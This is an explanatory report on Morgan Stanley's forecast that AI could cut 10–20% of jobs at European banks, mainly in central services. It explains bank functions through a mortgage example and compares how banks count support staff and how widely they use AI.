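# Why Morgan Stanley's 2026 forecast expects AI to cut European banks' central services

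## The forecast, its revision in May 2026, and the bank functions it names

Morgan Stanley is an American investment bank whose analysts research companies for investors. At the end of 2025, its European bank analysts forecast that the industry could cut one job in ten by 2030. That would be about 212,000 jobs at the 35 lenders they studied, which employ about 2.12 million people. They attributed the cuts to the combined effect of banks adopting artificial intelligence (AI) and closing branches as more of their business moves online. The Financial Times first reported the forecast, and The Irish Times' *AI is forecast to ‘put 200,000 European banking jobs at risk’* reprints the article in full.

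Morgan Stanley's analysts expected the job losses mainly in what they called "central services" rather than in branches. The term covers a bank's back office, middle office, risk management and compliance, whose staff seldom meet customers. In May 2026 the analysts wrote a second note, this time with a range of 10% to 20%. Much of the press reported, not quite accurately, that they had doubled their forecast.

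The forecast is that the 35 banks could cut 212,000 jobs. They have not jointly promised to do so, although some have plans of their own. The Dutch bank ABN Amro, for example, said in November 2025 that it would cut about a fifth of its full-time staff by 2028. The analysts were writing for investors, who want to know what a bank will earn and so see a job mostly as a cost.

### One mortgage, from application to repayment

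The bank functions are easier to understand through an example. A couple wants to borrow €300,000 over 25 years to buy a flat, with the interest rate fixed for the first ten years. The details differ by country and bank, but the work is much the same.

The couple start with an adviser, in a branch or on the phone. The adviser works in the **front office**, which includes everyone who deals with customers or brings in revenue. Traders who buy and sell bonds for the bank also belong to it, though they may never speak to a borrower. The adviser asks what the couple earn and how much they can put down, explains the rates, and collects their payslips, bank statements and identity papers. Most of the bank's work on the loan comes after this meeting.

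Before the bank takes the couple on, the law requires it to establish their identity and judge what risk they pose. When a company wants an account, the bank must also find out who really owns it. Bankers call these checks KYC, for "know your customer". For the couple, they may take minutes if the bank only has to look at two passports, search the sanctions lists and ask about the deposit. They take much longer if the deposit arrived last month from an uncle's company abroad. **Compliance**, the function that makes sure the bank follows the law, sets the rules for these checks. It also deals with matters such as how advisers may sell a mortgage and what the bank may do with personal data.

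Meanwhile, a person or a piece of software has to read the bundle. This is a job for the **back office**, whose staff carry out and record what others have agreed. They enter the figures from the payslips, request the missing page of a bank statement, order a valuation of the flat and check a credit register for the couple's other debts.

Now the bank has to decide whether to lend. **Risk management** is the function that measures and limits what a bank can lose. In this case, the couple may stop paying and the flat may then sell for less than the debt, which bankers call credit risk. The risk department does not usually review each ordinary application. It sets limits on the size of the loan relative to the flat's value and on the instalment relative to the couple's income, and it maintains the scoring model that applies them. An application well within the limits goes through. One near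 the edge, for example because one of the couple is self-employed and has only two thin years of accounts, goes to a credit officer, who reads the file and decides.

If the answer is yes, the file returns to the back office. Staff there draw up the contract, send the money, make sure the bank's claim on the flat is entered in the land register, and open the loan account. The bank then has to collect 300 monthly instalments, divide each one between interest and principal, and record it. If an instalment bounces, or the couple ask to change the payment date, the back office handles it.

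The **middle office** is the hardest of these functions for borrowers to see, because it rarely deals with individual mortgages. The bank has promised this couple and thousands of others a fixed rate for ten years, but the interest it pays savers may change next month. To protect itself, it can agree a swap with another bank, a contract under which it pays a fixed rate and receives a variable one. The dealer who agrees the swap works in the front office. Middle-office staff check that the recorded terms match what the dealer agreed, calculate the swap's value each day, and monitor whether the dealer stays within the limits. The back office makes the payments.

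Risk management also sets those limits. Besides credit risk, it covers market risk (losses when interest rates or prices move) and operational risk (losses from a mistake, a fraud or a broken system). If a clerk forgets the land register and the couple later default, the bank has an operational loss, perhaps a large one. As the example suggests, the middle office and risk management do closely related work, and banks differ in how they divide it between the two.

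Suppose that in the ninth year the couple repay €120,000 in a single payment, from an account the bank has never seen. Monitoring software raises an alert. An analyst looks for an innocent explanation, such as an inheritance, and if the payment still seems suspicious, the bank reports it to the authorities. This monitoring and the KYC checks at the start make up a large part of anti-money-laundering (AML) work. Compliance is responsible for it, although in some banks operations staff clear the alerts.

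When the last instalment arrives, the back office confirms that nothing more is owed, closes the account and asks the land registry to remove the bank's claim. Everyone who handled the loan in those 25 years worked in central services, except the adviser and the dealer.

### What is public about the first forecast

Morgan Stanley has not published its research note, so the main evidence for the forecast is the Financial Times article. PYMNTS's *AI Could Help Eliminate 200K EU Banking Jobs By 2030* dates that article to Wednesday 31 December 2025. People often call it the January forecast, probably because much of the press covered it in the new year, and this report keeps that name for convenience.

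It is harder to establish when the analysts wrote the note itself. They had set out their views on European banks for 2026 by 18 December 2025, when Evans (2025) described them for the investment platform interactive investor in *Will banks continue their strong run in 2026?*. The job forecast may come from the same research, but this is a guess, because Evans wrote about share prices, dividends and loan growth and mentioned neither AI nor job cuts.

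The Financial Times did not name the 35 lenders or divide the 212,000 jobs among the functions, and these gaps matter more than the date. Later accounts in other outlets have not filled either gap. Without that breakdown, "most likely" in central services could mean 55% of the cuts or 90%. It is also unclear whether a "European banking job" is a job in Europe or a job at a European bank. The difference is considerable for a group like HSBC, which has some 200,000 staff and a large business in Asia.

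Later reports contain details that the Financial Times text lacks, and these need some care. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Morgan Stanley*, read here in machine translation from Italian, describes AI as *leading to* branch closures, whereas the Financial Times gives AI and branch closures as separate reasons for fewer staff. The Italian report also gives 2.12 million as the number of people employed by banks across the continent, but that is the headcount of the 35 lenders. These look like ordinary slips in a short news item, but the first changes the argument, because if AI causes the closures, then all 212,000 job cuts are due to AI.

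The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its forecast*, published after the May note, says the January forecast concentrated the losses in the back office, in KYC and AML compliance and in middle-office risk monitoring. This list is plausible and more precise than anything in the Financial Times. It may come from the note by way of another report, or it may be a journalist's guess at what compliance staff do. The same article shows a small sign of loose copying. It quotes Slawomir Krupa, the chief executive of Société Générale, as saying "in March" that "nothing is sacred" in his cost-cutting, which a reader in May 2026 would take to mean two months earlier. The Financial Times had already reported the remark in December, so Krupa made it in March 2025 at the latest. It seems safest to credit the analysts with the four broad functions and to treat the more detailed list as unconfirmed.

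### The note of 28 May 2026

Like the first note, the second is not public, but the press has reported more of its figures. According to eFinancialCareers' *Morgan Stanley thinks European banks are full of old staff*, the analysts now expected AI to displace 10% to 20% of jobs at European banks over the next five years, much of it by attrition, where banks don't replace people who retire or resign. They put the saving at 4% to 9% of costs. TechRadar's *20% of European Bank jobs at risk due to AI replacement*, drawing on a Bloomberg report, also cites a 30% productivity gain from generative AI, which produces text or code and can read and summarise documents.

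The note also gives a figure for central services, but only for HSBC, which the analysts thought could lose 20% of its headcount there. No comparable figure has appeared for European banks as a group.

The date comes from Lipana and Lozano (2026), who write for the data company S&P Global, and so does the figure that shareholders would probably look at first. This is the cost-to-income ratio, a bank's operating costs divided by its income. A bank that spends €52 to bring in €100 has a ratio of 52%, and a lower ratio means a more efficient bank. European banks taken together stood at 52% at the end of 2025. The analysts reckoned that a 10% cut in staff would bring them down to 50% over five years, and that a 20% cut would bring them to 47%. (With income unchanged, savings of 4% and 9% would take a ratio of 52% to almost exactly those two figures.)

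Cost-to-income ratios vary widely between banks, and much of the variation has nothing to do with staff. Lipana and Lozano report that in the first quarter of 2026 the ratio was about 41% at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and about 72% at the Swiss bank UBS. The highest ratio among the 44 large banks in their sample was 73%, at OP Pohjola of Finland, up some 20 points from a year earlier. OP Pohjola's costs rose by 5.5%, but its income fell by a fifth, largely because its investments lost value.

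The ratio can improve in the same way without job cuts. Analysts whose forecasts S&P Global collected expect revenue at Europe's largest banks to grow by 9.4% over the two years to 2028 and costs by only 2.3%, which would lower the median ratio by a little over two points. Morgan Stanley's analysts expect about the same improvement from cutting one job in ten. The two estimates cover different groups of banks, and the improvements may partly overlap, since S&P Global cites gains from AI as one reason costs should grow slowly. Still, if European banks report a ratio of 50% in a few years, that alone will not show that they cut the jobs.

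Morgan Stanley's revision in May 2026 made its January forecast, a 10% cut in jobs, the lower end of a range that reaches 20%. A 10% cut is therefore still consistent with the forecast. eFinancialCareers and Lipana and Lozano report both percentages, and Lipana and Lozano give a separate cost-to-income ratio for each. The Next Web, TechRadar and Norman (2026), in *From mild to wild*, a column for the London paper City AM, described the forecast as having doubled. The Next Web gave the increase as 200,000 jobs to roughly 400,000. The larger number uses only the top of the range, since 20% of 2.12 million jobs is 424,000.

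The headlines had some basis. From what is public, the analysts gave a single figure in January and by May were willing to consider one twice as large. The first note may also have contained a range that the Financial Times left out, but this can't be checked without the note. The Next Web attributes the change to more banks publicly committing to restructure around AI, and to productivity gains that seemed to be arriving sooner than forecasters had assumed. The first explanation is partly right. Standard Chartered announced its plan to cut thousands of jobs in May 2026, and eFinancialCareers lists the plan, which would cut 15% of the jobs in the bank's central functions, among the cases the analysts cite. But ABN Amro's plan, which The Next Web puts first among its evidence, was already in the Financial Times article in December.

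The second reason is harder to reconcile with the published numbers. In December the analysts had already written that many banks quoted efficiency gains of 30% from AI and further digitalisation, and the figure in May was again 30%. An efficiency gain means doing the same work with less labour, or more work with the same labour, so a bank can achieve one without cutting jobs. If the gain stayed at 30% while the top estimate for job cuts rose from 10% to 20%, the analysts presumably changed their view of how much of the gain bank managers would turn into cuts, or how soon.

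Morgan Stanley does not seem to have revised the forecast again by early December 2026. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026), a Newsweek article of 23 October about 5,000 job cuts at Barclays, quoted the first forecast of more than 200,000 jobs, correctly dated it to late 2025, and omitted the May range. This is weak evidence, because a journalist can easily miss an update. Morgan Stanley has also kept publishing on the sector. Bolsamania's *Morgan Stanley apuesta por "las eficiencias" de los bancos europeos* (2026) covered its preferred bank shares in June. A newer job estimate could be in a note that no reporter has written up. Until one appears, the May range of 10% to 20% over five years is the current forecast.

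## What counts as central services, and how many bank staff work there

The effect of the forecast cuts on central services depends on how many people work there. No public account of Morgan Stanley's two notes gives that number, and banks don't publish it under that name. The term has no standard definition, and each bank groups its staff to suit its own management. Three large banks publish enough to give a range, from about a third of staff to nearly two-thirds. The gap comes more from what the banks count than from real differences in how they work.

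### Standard Chartered, ING and Deutsche Bank

Standard Chartered, a London bank that does most of its business in Asia and Africa, has the simplest split between support and business staff. Its *Half Year Report 2026* (2026) lists 81,892 employees at the end of 2025, with 52,271 (64%) in "support services" and 29,621 in "business". The bank defines business staff as employees "directly under the remit of the businesses", meaning the divisions that sell to customers. This classifies people by whom they report to rather than by the work they do, so the support figure probably includes lawyers, recruiters and software developers, none of whom clearly belong to the four functions in Morgan Stanley's forecast.

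Journalists use other names for the same staff. When the bank announced in May 2026 that it would cut 15% of its "corporate function roles" by 2030, Aaj News' *StanChart to cut over 7,000 jobs, boost AI* (2026) cited a Reuters calculation that more than 52,000 staff held such roles, which is evidently the support-services figure. Li's *StanChart targets higher return, to reduce more than 7,000 roles by 2030* (2026), a Reuters report from the same day, used an older count of about 51,000 and described support services as "equivalent to back office positions". That description is too loose, because a reader who took it literally would think nearly two-thirds of the bank's staff process payments and loans.

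The figure for ING, the largest Dutch bank, is much lower. ING presented its operations to investors at a Morgan Stanley conference in March 2026. Quartr's *ING Groep (INGA) Morgan Stanley European Financials Conference 2026 summary* (2026) puts about one-third of the workforce under the chief operating officer, who runs operations, business support, payments, KYC and AML work, data, analytics and AI. That fraction is not in the slides, so it probably comes from what an ING manager said at the conference.

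ING's third excludes technology, which has its own chief, and apparently also risk management and the compliance department, which Quartr's list does not mention. But it includes some work that this report classes as compliance. In its slides, ING (2026) counts about 6,000 FTEs (full-time equivalents) in KYC and related activities as part of operations. If a bank placed the same 6,000 under its head of compliance, it would report a smaller operations department and a larger compliance department, but the work and the total for central services would not change.

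Deutsche Bank publishes the most useful staff breakdown because it has three categories, while Standard Chartered's has two. Its *Financial Data Supplement Q1 2026* (2026) divides the staff of its business divisions into front office, "business-aligned operations" and "allocated central infrastructure". Judging by the names, business-aligned staff handle one division's operations, while central infrastructure staff serve the whole bank, which assigns a share of them to each division on paper. The private bank, the corporate bank and asset management together had 68,406 FTEs at the end of March 2026, about three-quarters of the group. Of these, 38% worked in the front office, 27% in business-aligned operations and 35% in central infrastructure.

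So Deutsche Bank's central services could be 35% or 62% of staff in these divisions, depending on whether business-aligned staff are included. The lower figure is close to ING's third and the higher one to Standard Chartered's 64%. The categories differ, so the match is weak evidence, but it suggests that the three banks are more alike than their headline numbers are.

Some of the variation reflects real differences between banks, however. In Deutsche Bank's private bank, which serves individuals and has most of the branches, 44% of staff work in the front office. In the corporate bank, which handles payments, trade finance and loans for companies, only 30% do. A bank with many branches will therefore tend to have a smaller share of its staff in central services on any definition. The 35 banks in the forecast include very different kinds of bank.

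The units also differ slightly, because Standard Chartered counts employees and the other two count FTEs. If part-time work is more common in branches than in head offices, counting employees gives central services a slightly smaller share than counting FTEs would.

### Five hard cases

Including or excluding **software developers** changes the count most. A developer who maintains a payment system never meets a customer, so the job is central in the everyday sense, but none of Morgan Stanley's four functions is technology. ING's slides allow a rough estimate of how many people this involves. The bank has about 14,000 FTEs in service hubs in Slovakia, Turkey, Poland, Romania, Spain and the Philippines. They are more than 20% of its staff, so the total is below 70,000. The hubs hold 40% of operations staff and 27% of technology staff. If operations means the third of staff under the chief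 operating officer, which is at most about 23,000 people, about 9,300 of them work in hubs. If everyone else in the hubs works in technology, ING has roughly 17,000 technology staff, a quarter of the bank. Counting them as central along with the chief operating officer's staff brings the total close to 60%. The estimate is crude, because the hubs may also house other functions, but the effect is clearly large.

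Including developers in the count could also hide job cuts. Quartr reports that ING is reducing its operations staff by more than 1,000 FTEs a year while adding engineers and people in other parts of the business. A count that combined operations with technology would show a smaller fall than one of operations alone.

**Call-centre staff** talk to customers, so by this report's definition they belong to the front office. ING seems to classify them differently, since it lists fewer calls and chats among the results of its work on operations. Its staff handled 43% fewer of these contacts in 2025 than in 2021. If a chatbot replaces a call-centre worker, one bank may record a job lost in operations and another a job lost in customer service. Counting these workers as central makes central services larger and adds some of the jobs that chatbots can most readily replace.

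Loan underwriters, like the credit officer in the mortgage example, do risk-management work, but at many banks they report to the head of the division that sells the loans. Under Standard Chartered's test they are business staff, and Deutsche Bank might count them in the front office or in business-aligned operations. Counting by reporting line therefore gives a lower figure for central services than counting by task.

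The reverse can happen with a compliance officer who sits among the traders and listens to their calls but reports to the head of compliance. Standard Chartered would class her as support staff, apparently even if the trading business paid her whole salary, because its definition of support includes employees whose costs the bank fully recharges to the businesses. If she reported to the head of trading, she would count as business staff. There are probably too few people like her to change the total much, but a few hundred can be a noticeable share of compliance staff.

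**Contractors** do not normally appear in these figures. Banks hire outside firms to write software, check customer files and answer phones, and the people who do this work are not bank employees. ING lists having fewer external staff as one benefit of its hubs. If a bank ends a contract with an outside firm because software now does the work, the bank saves money and people lose work, but its reported headcount stays the same. If it replaces 500 contractors with 400 employees, its headcount rises by 400 although 100 fewer people do the job. Leaving contractors out makes central services look smaller than they are. The forecast's figure of 2.12 million jobs probably excludes them too.

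### When the boundary moves

Banks also change which staff they count as support from one report to the next. Between December 2025 and June 2026, Standard Chartered's support services shrank by 1,796 people, from 52,271 to 50,475. According to a footnote, about 1,200 people moved from support to the businesses through reorganisation. Without that move, support services would have shrunk by only about 600, or a little over 1%. The bank had just announced large cuts, so readers could easily mistake the whole fall for a first result of them. The bank's total headcount fell by 219.

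Deutsche Bank's figures contain a smaller example. In January 2026, its *Financial Data Supplement Q4 2025* (2026) reported 27,320 FTEs in the corporate bank at the end of December. Three months later, Deutsche Bank revised the figure for that date to 26,886 after changing the make-up of its divisions. This lowered the corporate bank's reported staffing by 434 FTEs, more than half of them in the front office, without anyone having to leave the bank. There is no reason to suspect either bank of trying to mislead, and Standard Chartered disclosed its transfer. Anyone who checks the forecast in 2030 will probably rely on tables like these and will need to read the footnotes for such changes.

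A bank's description of its cuts can also mislead readers about where its staff numbers are falling. Deutsche Bank (2026) reported in its 2025 results that it had completed a €2.5 billion efficiency programme, with workforce reductions "notably in non-client-facing roles". Yet in the three divisions above, the front office shrank by 770 FTEs during 2025 and business-aligned operations by only 63, while allocated central infrastructure grew by 519. Both can be true, because the bank may have made most of the cuts before 2025, hired new central staff while letting others go, or assigned these divisions a larger share of its existing central staff.

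### How deep the cuts would go

The more staff the definition of central services covers, the smaller the percentage cut implied by the forecast. The calculations here are this report's own, not Morgan Stanley's, and assume that all 212,000 cuts fall on central services. If central services account for half of the 35 banks' staff, or 1.06 million people, they would shrink by 20%. If they account for a third, or about 707,000 people, they would shrink by 30%. At 62%, the share under the wider count at Deutsche Bank, they would shrink by 16%.

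The analysts expected most of the cuts, though not all, to fall in central services, and branch closures mainly affect the front office. The table therefore shows the results if central services take all of the 212,000 cuts, three-quarters of them, or half, the lower limit of "most".

| Central services' share of all staff | All cuts fall there | Three-quarters fall there | Half fall there |
|---|---|---|---|
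| One-third | 30% | 22.5% | 15% |
| One-half | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| 62% | 16% | 12% | 8% |

If central services hold 62% of a bank's staff, as in the bottom row, and the bank cuts every department by a tenth, 62% of the cuts fall on central services. The forecast that cuts will fall "mostly in central services" would then be true even if AI affected those departments no more than any other. The forecast is a much stronger claim on the narrow count. If central services hold only a third of staff, they can take more than half of the cuts only by losing jobs at more than twice the rate of the rest of the bank. The analysts presumably meant something closer to this, since they singled out central services, but it is unclear from the public accounts of their work which count they used.

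Standard Chartered plans a 15% cut in a group that makes up 64% of its staff. That comes to 9.6% of the whole bank, almost the one job in ten of the first forecast, without any cuts in the businesses. The possible 20% cut in HSBC's central services, from the May note, would amount to 10% of HSBC's staff if central services make up half of the total, but less than 7% if they make up a third.

At the upper end of the May range, a 20% cut, every figure in the table doubles. If all those cuts fell on a third of the banks' staff, that third would shrink by 60% in five years. Standard Chartered's plan and the HSBC estimate are both far smaller. A 20% cut across the industry is more plausible if central services include technology and the operations staff inside business divisions, or if a large part of the losses comes from branches and other customer-facing work.

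## Why the analysts expect the cuts in central services

The public accounts of Morgan Stanley's two notes name the functions where the analysts expect most of the cuts, but give only part of their reasoning. The full case has four premises:

1. Work in central services follows set procedures and consists mostly of documents and data, which AI can now handle.
2. These teams cost money and bring in none.
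3. Earlier rounds of cost-cutting have run out of steam, so banks need a new source of savings.
4. Investors are pressing European banks to lower their costs, above all in France and Germany.

Only the point about earlier cost-cutting clearly comes from Morgan Stanley, since the Financial Times article, as reprinted in The Irish Times, credits it to the analysts. The same article describes the pressure from investors without attributing that point to them. The phrase about staff who "don't directly generate revenues" is from eFinancialCareers, and it is unclear whether the analysts used it. The claim about procedural work comes from other forecasters. Morgan Stanley's analysts may well hold all four views, which are common among people who study banks.

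The case for cutting central services in particular depends on the kind of work people do there and on that work bringing in no revenue. Investor pressure and a lack of other ways to save money explain why banks would cut jobs at all, but they would explain branch closures just as well.

### Work with documents and data

Tomasz Noetzel, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, said in January 2025 that "any jobs involving routine, repetitive tasks are at risk" (Fortune, *Wall Street job losses may top 200,000 as AI replaces roles*, 2025). He added that AI would change such jobs more than eliminate them. The couple's mortgage involves tasks of this kind, such as reading a payslip, comparing it with a rule and entering a figure that a colleague can check.

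But banks have been automating routine work for decades, so much of what is left for people is not routine. On this view, computers took over the "procedural" work long ago. Software already collects the couple's 300 instalments, while staff deal with the one that bounces, the self-employed applicant with two years of thin accounts, and the deposit from an uncle's company abroad.

One argument for expecting the cuts is that people kept much of the work in central services only because older software could not read the material, such as letters, scanned contracts, or accounts in an unfamiliar layout. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts common rules for banks, stresses that AI can analyse large and unstructured datasets. Its *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) lists summarising and classifying documents among the uses the EBA has observed.

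This is a good reply, but it weakens the case for expecting cuts in central services in particular. If AI can handle exceptions and some judgement, it can also do a good deal of front-office work, and whether a job is routine matters less as the tools improve. The Chinese financial journalist 董, in *全球大行正“达成共识”*, summarised a Bloomberg story of June 2026 in which the employment lawyer David Parsons called the middle office vulnerable. Parsons also said that this wave of automation, unlike earlier ones, reaches more senior jobs. Carsten Maple, a professor at the University of Warwick, made a similar point to Cameron about software development and analysis.

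### What exposure scores can predict

Economists call a job exposed to AI if AI could do a large part of it or make that part much faster. To measure exposure, researchers usually break an occupation into tasks and have experts, workers or an AI model rate each one. One common test is whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. The occupation's score is some kind of average of its tasks' ratings.

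The clerk who handled the couple's loan copies figures from payslips and fills in standard contracts, and both tasks pass the test easily. Sorting out a claim that someone entered against the wrong flat probably fails. If seven of the clerk's ten tasks pass, a simple average gives an exposure of 70%. Clerical jobs tend to score high because so many of their tasks begin and end with text or numbers. But a front-office job can score high too, because an adviser also writes up meetings, compares products and prepares proposals.

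The American bank Citi estimated in June 2024 that 54% of banking jobs had a high potential for automation, Fortune reports. Citi also thought AI was likely to displace more jobs in banking than in any other sector. This supports the idea that AI can do much of what bank staff do, but it does not show that the highly automatable jobs are in central services. If central services hold a third of staff, the narrow count from the previous section, at least 21% of all bank jobs would be highly automatable and outside central services. If they hold 62%, the wide count, all the highly automatable jobs could be in central services.

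The score is a simple average that counts tasks and ignores how long each one takes, so 70% doesn't mean that seven clerks in ten will lose their jobs. A clerk may spend half the week on the three tasks in ten that AI cannot do. The score also leaves out the price of the software and the bank's willingness to rely on it.

Surveys of managers give a better idea of what firms have done with AI so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% on average over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

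The surveyed firms are of all kinds, and banks may well be ahead of the average. The answers also cover years when the tools were much weaker. Even so, they are a reason not to treat a high exposure score as a forecast. Citi's 54% estimates what software could do, while the 0.7% is what managers expect to happen at their own firms within three years.

### Where banks use AI now

The EBA reported in September 2025 that 92% of EU banks told supervisors they use AI, and the other 8% were testing or discussing it. Because the figure counts AI use anywhere in a bank, it is little help in comparing one function with another. The uses the EBA describes are also spread across the bank, and include credit scoring, money-laundering checks and risk modelling as well as customer profiling and chatbots.

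The EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), which 85 banks answered in the spring, divides AI by use. It asks which techniques a bank applies to each use, who developed the system and where it runs, but not how many employees work with the system or how much time they save. A bank that has given a document reader to 20 people could therefore give the same answers as one that has given it to 20,000.

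In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority survey banks and other regulated financial firms about their use of AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 75% of firms used AI, up from 58% in 2022. In the regulators' next survey, published on 26 October 2026, the figure was 86%, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

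The new survey also covered AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks using other software. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a Financial Times report, 80% of the firms had deployed agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, which suggests that people at most firms still supervise them closely. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and the regulators rely on the firms' own answers.

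Such figures depend heavily on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites another official survey, from early 2025, in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. Across the economy, larger firms were more than twice as likely to use AI as smaller ones, which probably explains part of the gap between this figure and the regulators' higher ones. Morgan Stanley studied large lenders, so the regulators' figures are probably the better guide.

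The European Central Bank, which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, was holding workshops in February 2026 on how banks use AI, according to PYMNTS's *European Central Bank Gauges Lenders’ Risks From AI*. Workshops may give a supervisor a fuller picture than a questionnaire, but they don't produce percentages that outsiders can compare.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) provides better evidence for the forecast's focus on central services. In it, four of the five most common uses of AI are back-office functions. Process automation is the most common, with 79% of respondents at least piloting it, followed by data visualisation at 75%. But the report's "back office" is broader than Morgan Stanley's, since staff throughout a bank make charts. The respondents also come from financial firms worldwide, not just European banks.

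*Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* (Chmiel, 2026) reports a similar result for EU securities firms, where only 13% of 847 AI projects served customers or investment functions. Securities firms are not banks, though, and counting projects gives a tool that writes up meetings the same weight as one that reads every loan file.

Firms have good reason to start with internal work, because an employee can catch a mistake before it reaches a customer. The pattern may therefore show where AI is safest to try first, and the largest job losses could still come elsewhere. Managers may not yet know where those losses will come either. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, 76% of respondents at large institutions found it hard to measure the value of their AI.

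### Staff who bring in no revenue

A bank that wants to save money has an obvious reason to start with teams that sell nothing. Standard Chartered's chief executive, Bill Winters, put this harshly when he spoke of replacing less valuable human capital with financial capital. Bilanz's *Banken bereiten den Boden für massiven Personalabbau vor* (2026) reports that he later apologised.

UniCredit, a large Italian bank, has half of its staff in the back office and wants to reduce that to a quarter, according to eFinancialCareers. The number of jobs lost would depend on how many back-office staff move to other roles. Out of every 100 employees, 50 now work in the back office. If the other 50 stay and nobody moves between the two groups, the back office has to shrink to about 17 people, a cut of two-thirds. But if the bank moves 25 people from the back office to the front office, it reaches the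 same target without cutting any jobs.

Morgan Stanley's figures offer weak evidence about which staff the analysts had in mind. Staff accounted for 61% of European banks' costs in 2025, so cutting a tenth of employees on average pay would save about 6% of all costs, and cutting a fifth would save about 12%. The analysts estimate lower savings of 4% and 9%. They may have assumed that the people who leave earn less than average, as clerks in central services often do. They may also have subtracted what banks will spend on software.

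Cutting central services carries a risk because they protect revenue, even if they don't produce it. A bank that fails to check its customers can face a large fine, and one that takes six weeks to approve a mortgage will lose the borrower to a rival. The risk is lower if a smaller team with better software can do the same work equally well, because the bank then keeps the protection and saves the salaries.

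A stronger version of the argument from revenue rests on what a bank can do with the time AI saves. If an adviser needs 30% less time per customer, the bank can have her see more customers and sell more. A KYC analyst who saves as much time per file still has only the bank's own customers to check. She can clear a backlog or check existing customers more often, but neither brings in much money. Morgan Stanley's analysts seem to expect gains in sales too. According to the business magazine Outlook Business, their May note mentioned extra revenue from better product recommendations and customer targeting.

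This argument works even if AI helps every department equally, and Morgan Stanley expects it to help well beyond central services. Its *How Banks Can Benefit From AI* (2026), published in March, estimates that AI tools should raise productivity by 20% to 50% over five to ten years in a wide range of functions, from financial advisers and trading desks to operations. If the gains are that widespread, the main reason to expect the cuts in central services is that banks have less use there for the time AI saves.

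### Wealth advisers and chatbots

HSBC's plans for its British wealth business do not fit this argument well, because they include cutting financial advisers, who deal with customers, bring in revenue and do much work that is not clerical. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that the bank would reduce the number of advisers there by 70% and cut about half of the division's management and specialist positions. Cameron, who summarises the report, notes that the figure for advisers came from people familiar with the plans. Bloomberg described the cuts as part of a wider effort to serve affluent clients more efficiently with AI.

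The forecast allows for such cases, since the analysts said that most cuts would come from central services, not all of them. The numbers may also be small. If the division employed 500 advisers, for example, a 70% cut would remove 350 jobs. That is less than 2% of the 20,000 that HSBC has committed to cutting with AI, according to eFinancialCareers. (That commitment may be less firm than it sounds. Outlook Business describes HSBC as only examining possible cuts, especially in the middle and back office.)

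Still, the bank seems to have decided that it could serve its clients with far fewer advisers, rather than use faster advisers mainly to win more business. That would make sense if the bank can't easily find more affluent clients, or if such clients are content to deal with software. Where either is true, working in the front office gives staff little protection from job cuts.

Chatbots raise the same problem on a larger scale. The EBA found that 55% of the banks it surveyed already used AI agents or general-purpose AI, the kind behind most current chatbots, in processes that involve consumers. Common uses were helping call-centre staff with requests and guiding customers so they could help themselves. If a bank counts its call centres as operations, as ING seems to, any job losses there would still fall in central services.

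Some of these tools do only part of a job. Barclays disclosed in February 2026 that generative AI had summarised more than 8 million customer calls since October 2025. It presented this as a way to make staff more efficient rather than to cut jobs. If each summary saved an employee one minute, the total would be about 133,000 hours, roughly what 240 full-time employees work in four months. The saving would be useful but small for a bank with about 100,000 staff.

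Other tools deal with customers directly, such as the assistant in the online bank Revolut's app, which analyses spending and manages cards. Cambridge Judge Business School found that young financial technology firms are ahead of established ones in using AI for customer support. If the older banks catch up, customer contact could account for a larger share of the cuts later in the decade.

Alvaro Serrano, Morgan Stanley's head of European bank research, argues in the firm's March article that customers still value trust, convenience and a nearby branch. He was explaining why customers leave their deposits where they are, not which staff a bank needs, but a manager who agreed with him would be slow to remove the people customers meet.

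### Why banks want new savings

Morgan Stanley's analysts see AI as a new opportunity to cut costs because, in their view, earlier cost-cutting has slowed. But the older methods evidently still work at some banks. Costs at a group of Europe's largest banks fell by almost 2% in 2025, after rising by 4.9% the year before, according to S&P Global, and EMARKETER's *Will AI cost Europe's banking sector 200,000 jobs?* points to huge staff reductions at European banks that have nothing to do with AI.

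The analysts' case is stronger if their claim is about staff costs. In S&P Global's figures, staff costs still grew in 2025, but more slowly than before. Their share of all costs has risen from 57% in 2018 to the 61% that Morgan Stanley gives for 2025. Perhaps earlier rounds of cost cutting saved more on buildings and other expenses than on pay. In that case, further large savings would have to come mainly from staff, though not necessarily from central services.

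Some of the AI savings that the forecast describes may also be in the banks' accounts already. Maria Parra, who rates European banks for the agency Morningstar DBRS, told S&P Global in April 2026 that technology was already helping them hold down costs. But Jason Napier, head of European bank research at UBS, had said in the Financial Times article four months earlier that banks were not yet more efficient, because they had not fully put the new tools to use.

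The pressure from investors is easier to document. Bank executives mentioned AI 514 times in the conference calls S&P Global analysed for the first quarter of 2026, up from 127 a year earlier. Mentions of costs reached their highest level in three years. Filippo Alloatti of the investment manager Federated Hermes said the conclusion of all this talk was always lower costs.

Investors also like to hear about AI, so banks have a reason to attribute to it cuts they would have made anyway. The Spanish bank Santander wants to lower its cost-to-income ratio by 9.3 percentage points by 2028, but expects only one point of that, about a ninth, to come from AI. When Barclays announced 5,000 job cuts in October 2026, its chief executive described AI as "the icing on the cake, not the cake".

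Cameron reports that Barclays said 60% of those cuts would fall on support functions. This does not clearly confirm the forecast, because the bank explained the figure by its need for fewer software developers, who are outside the four functions Morgan Stanley named. Sixty per cent is also slightly less than the share of staff that Standard Chartered counts as support. If Barclays has a similar mix, the cuts are spread about evenly across the bank.

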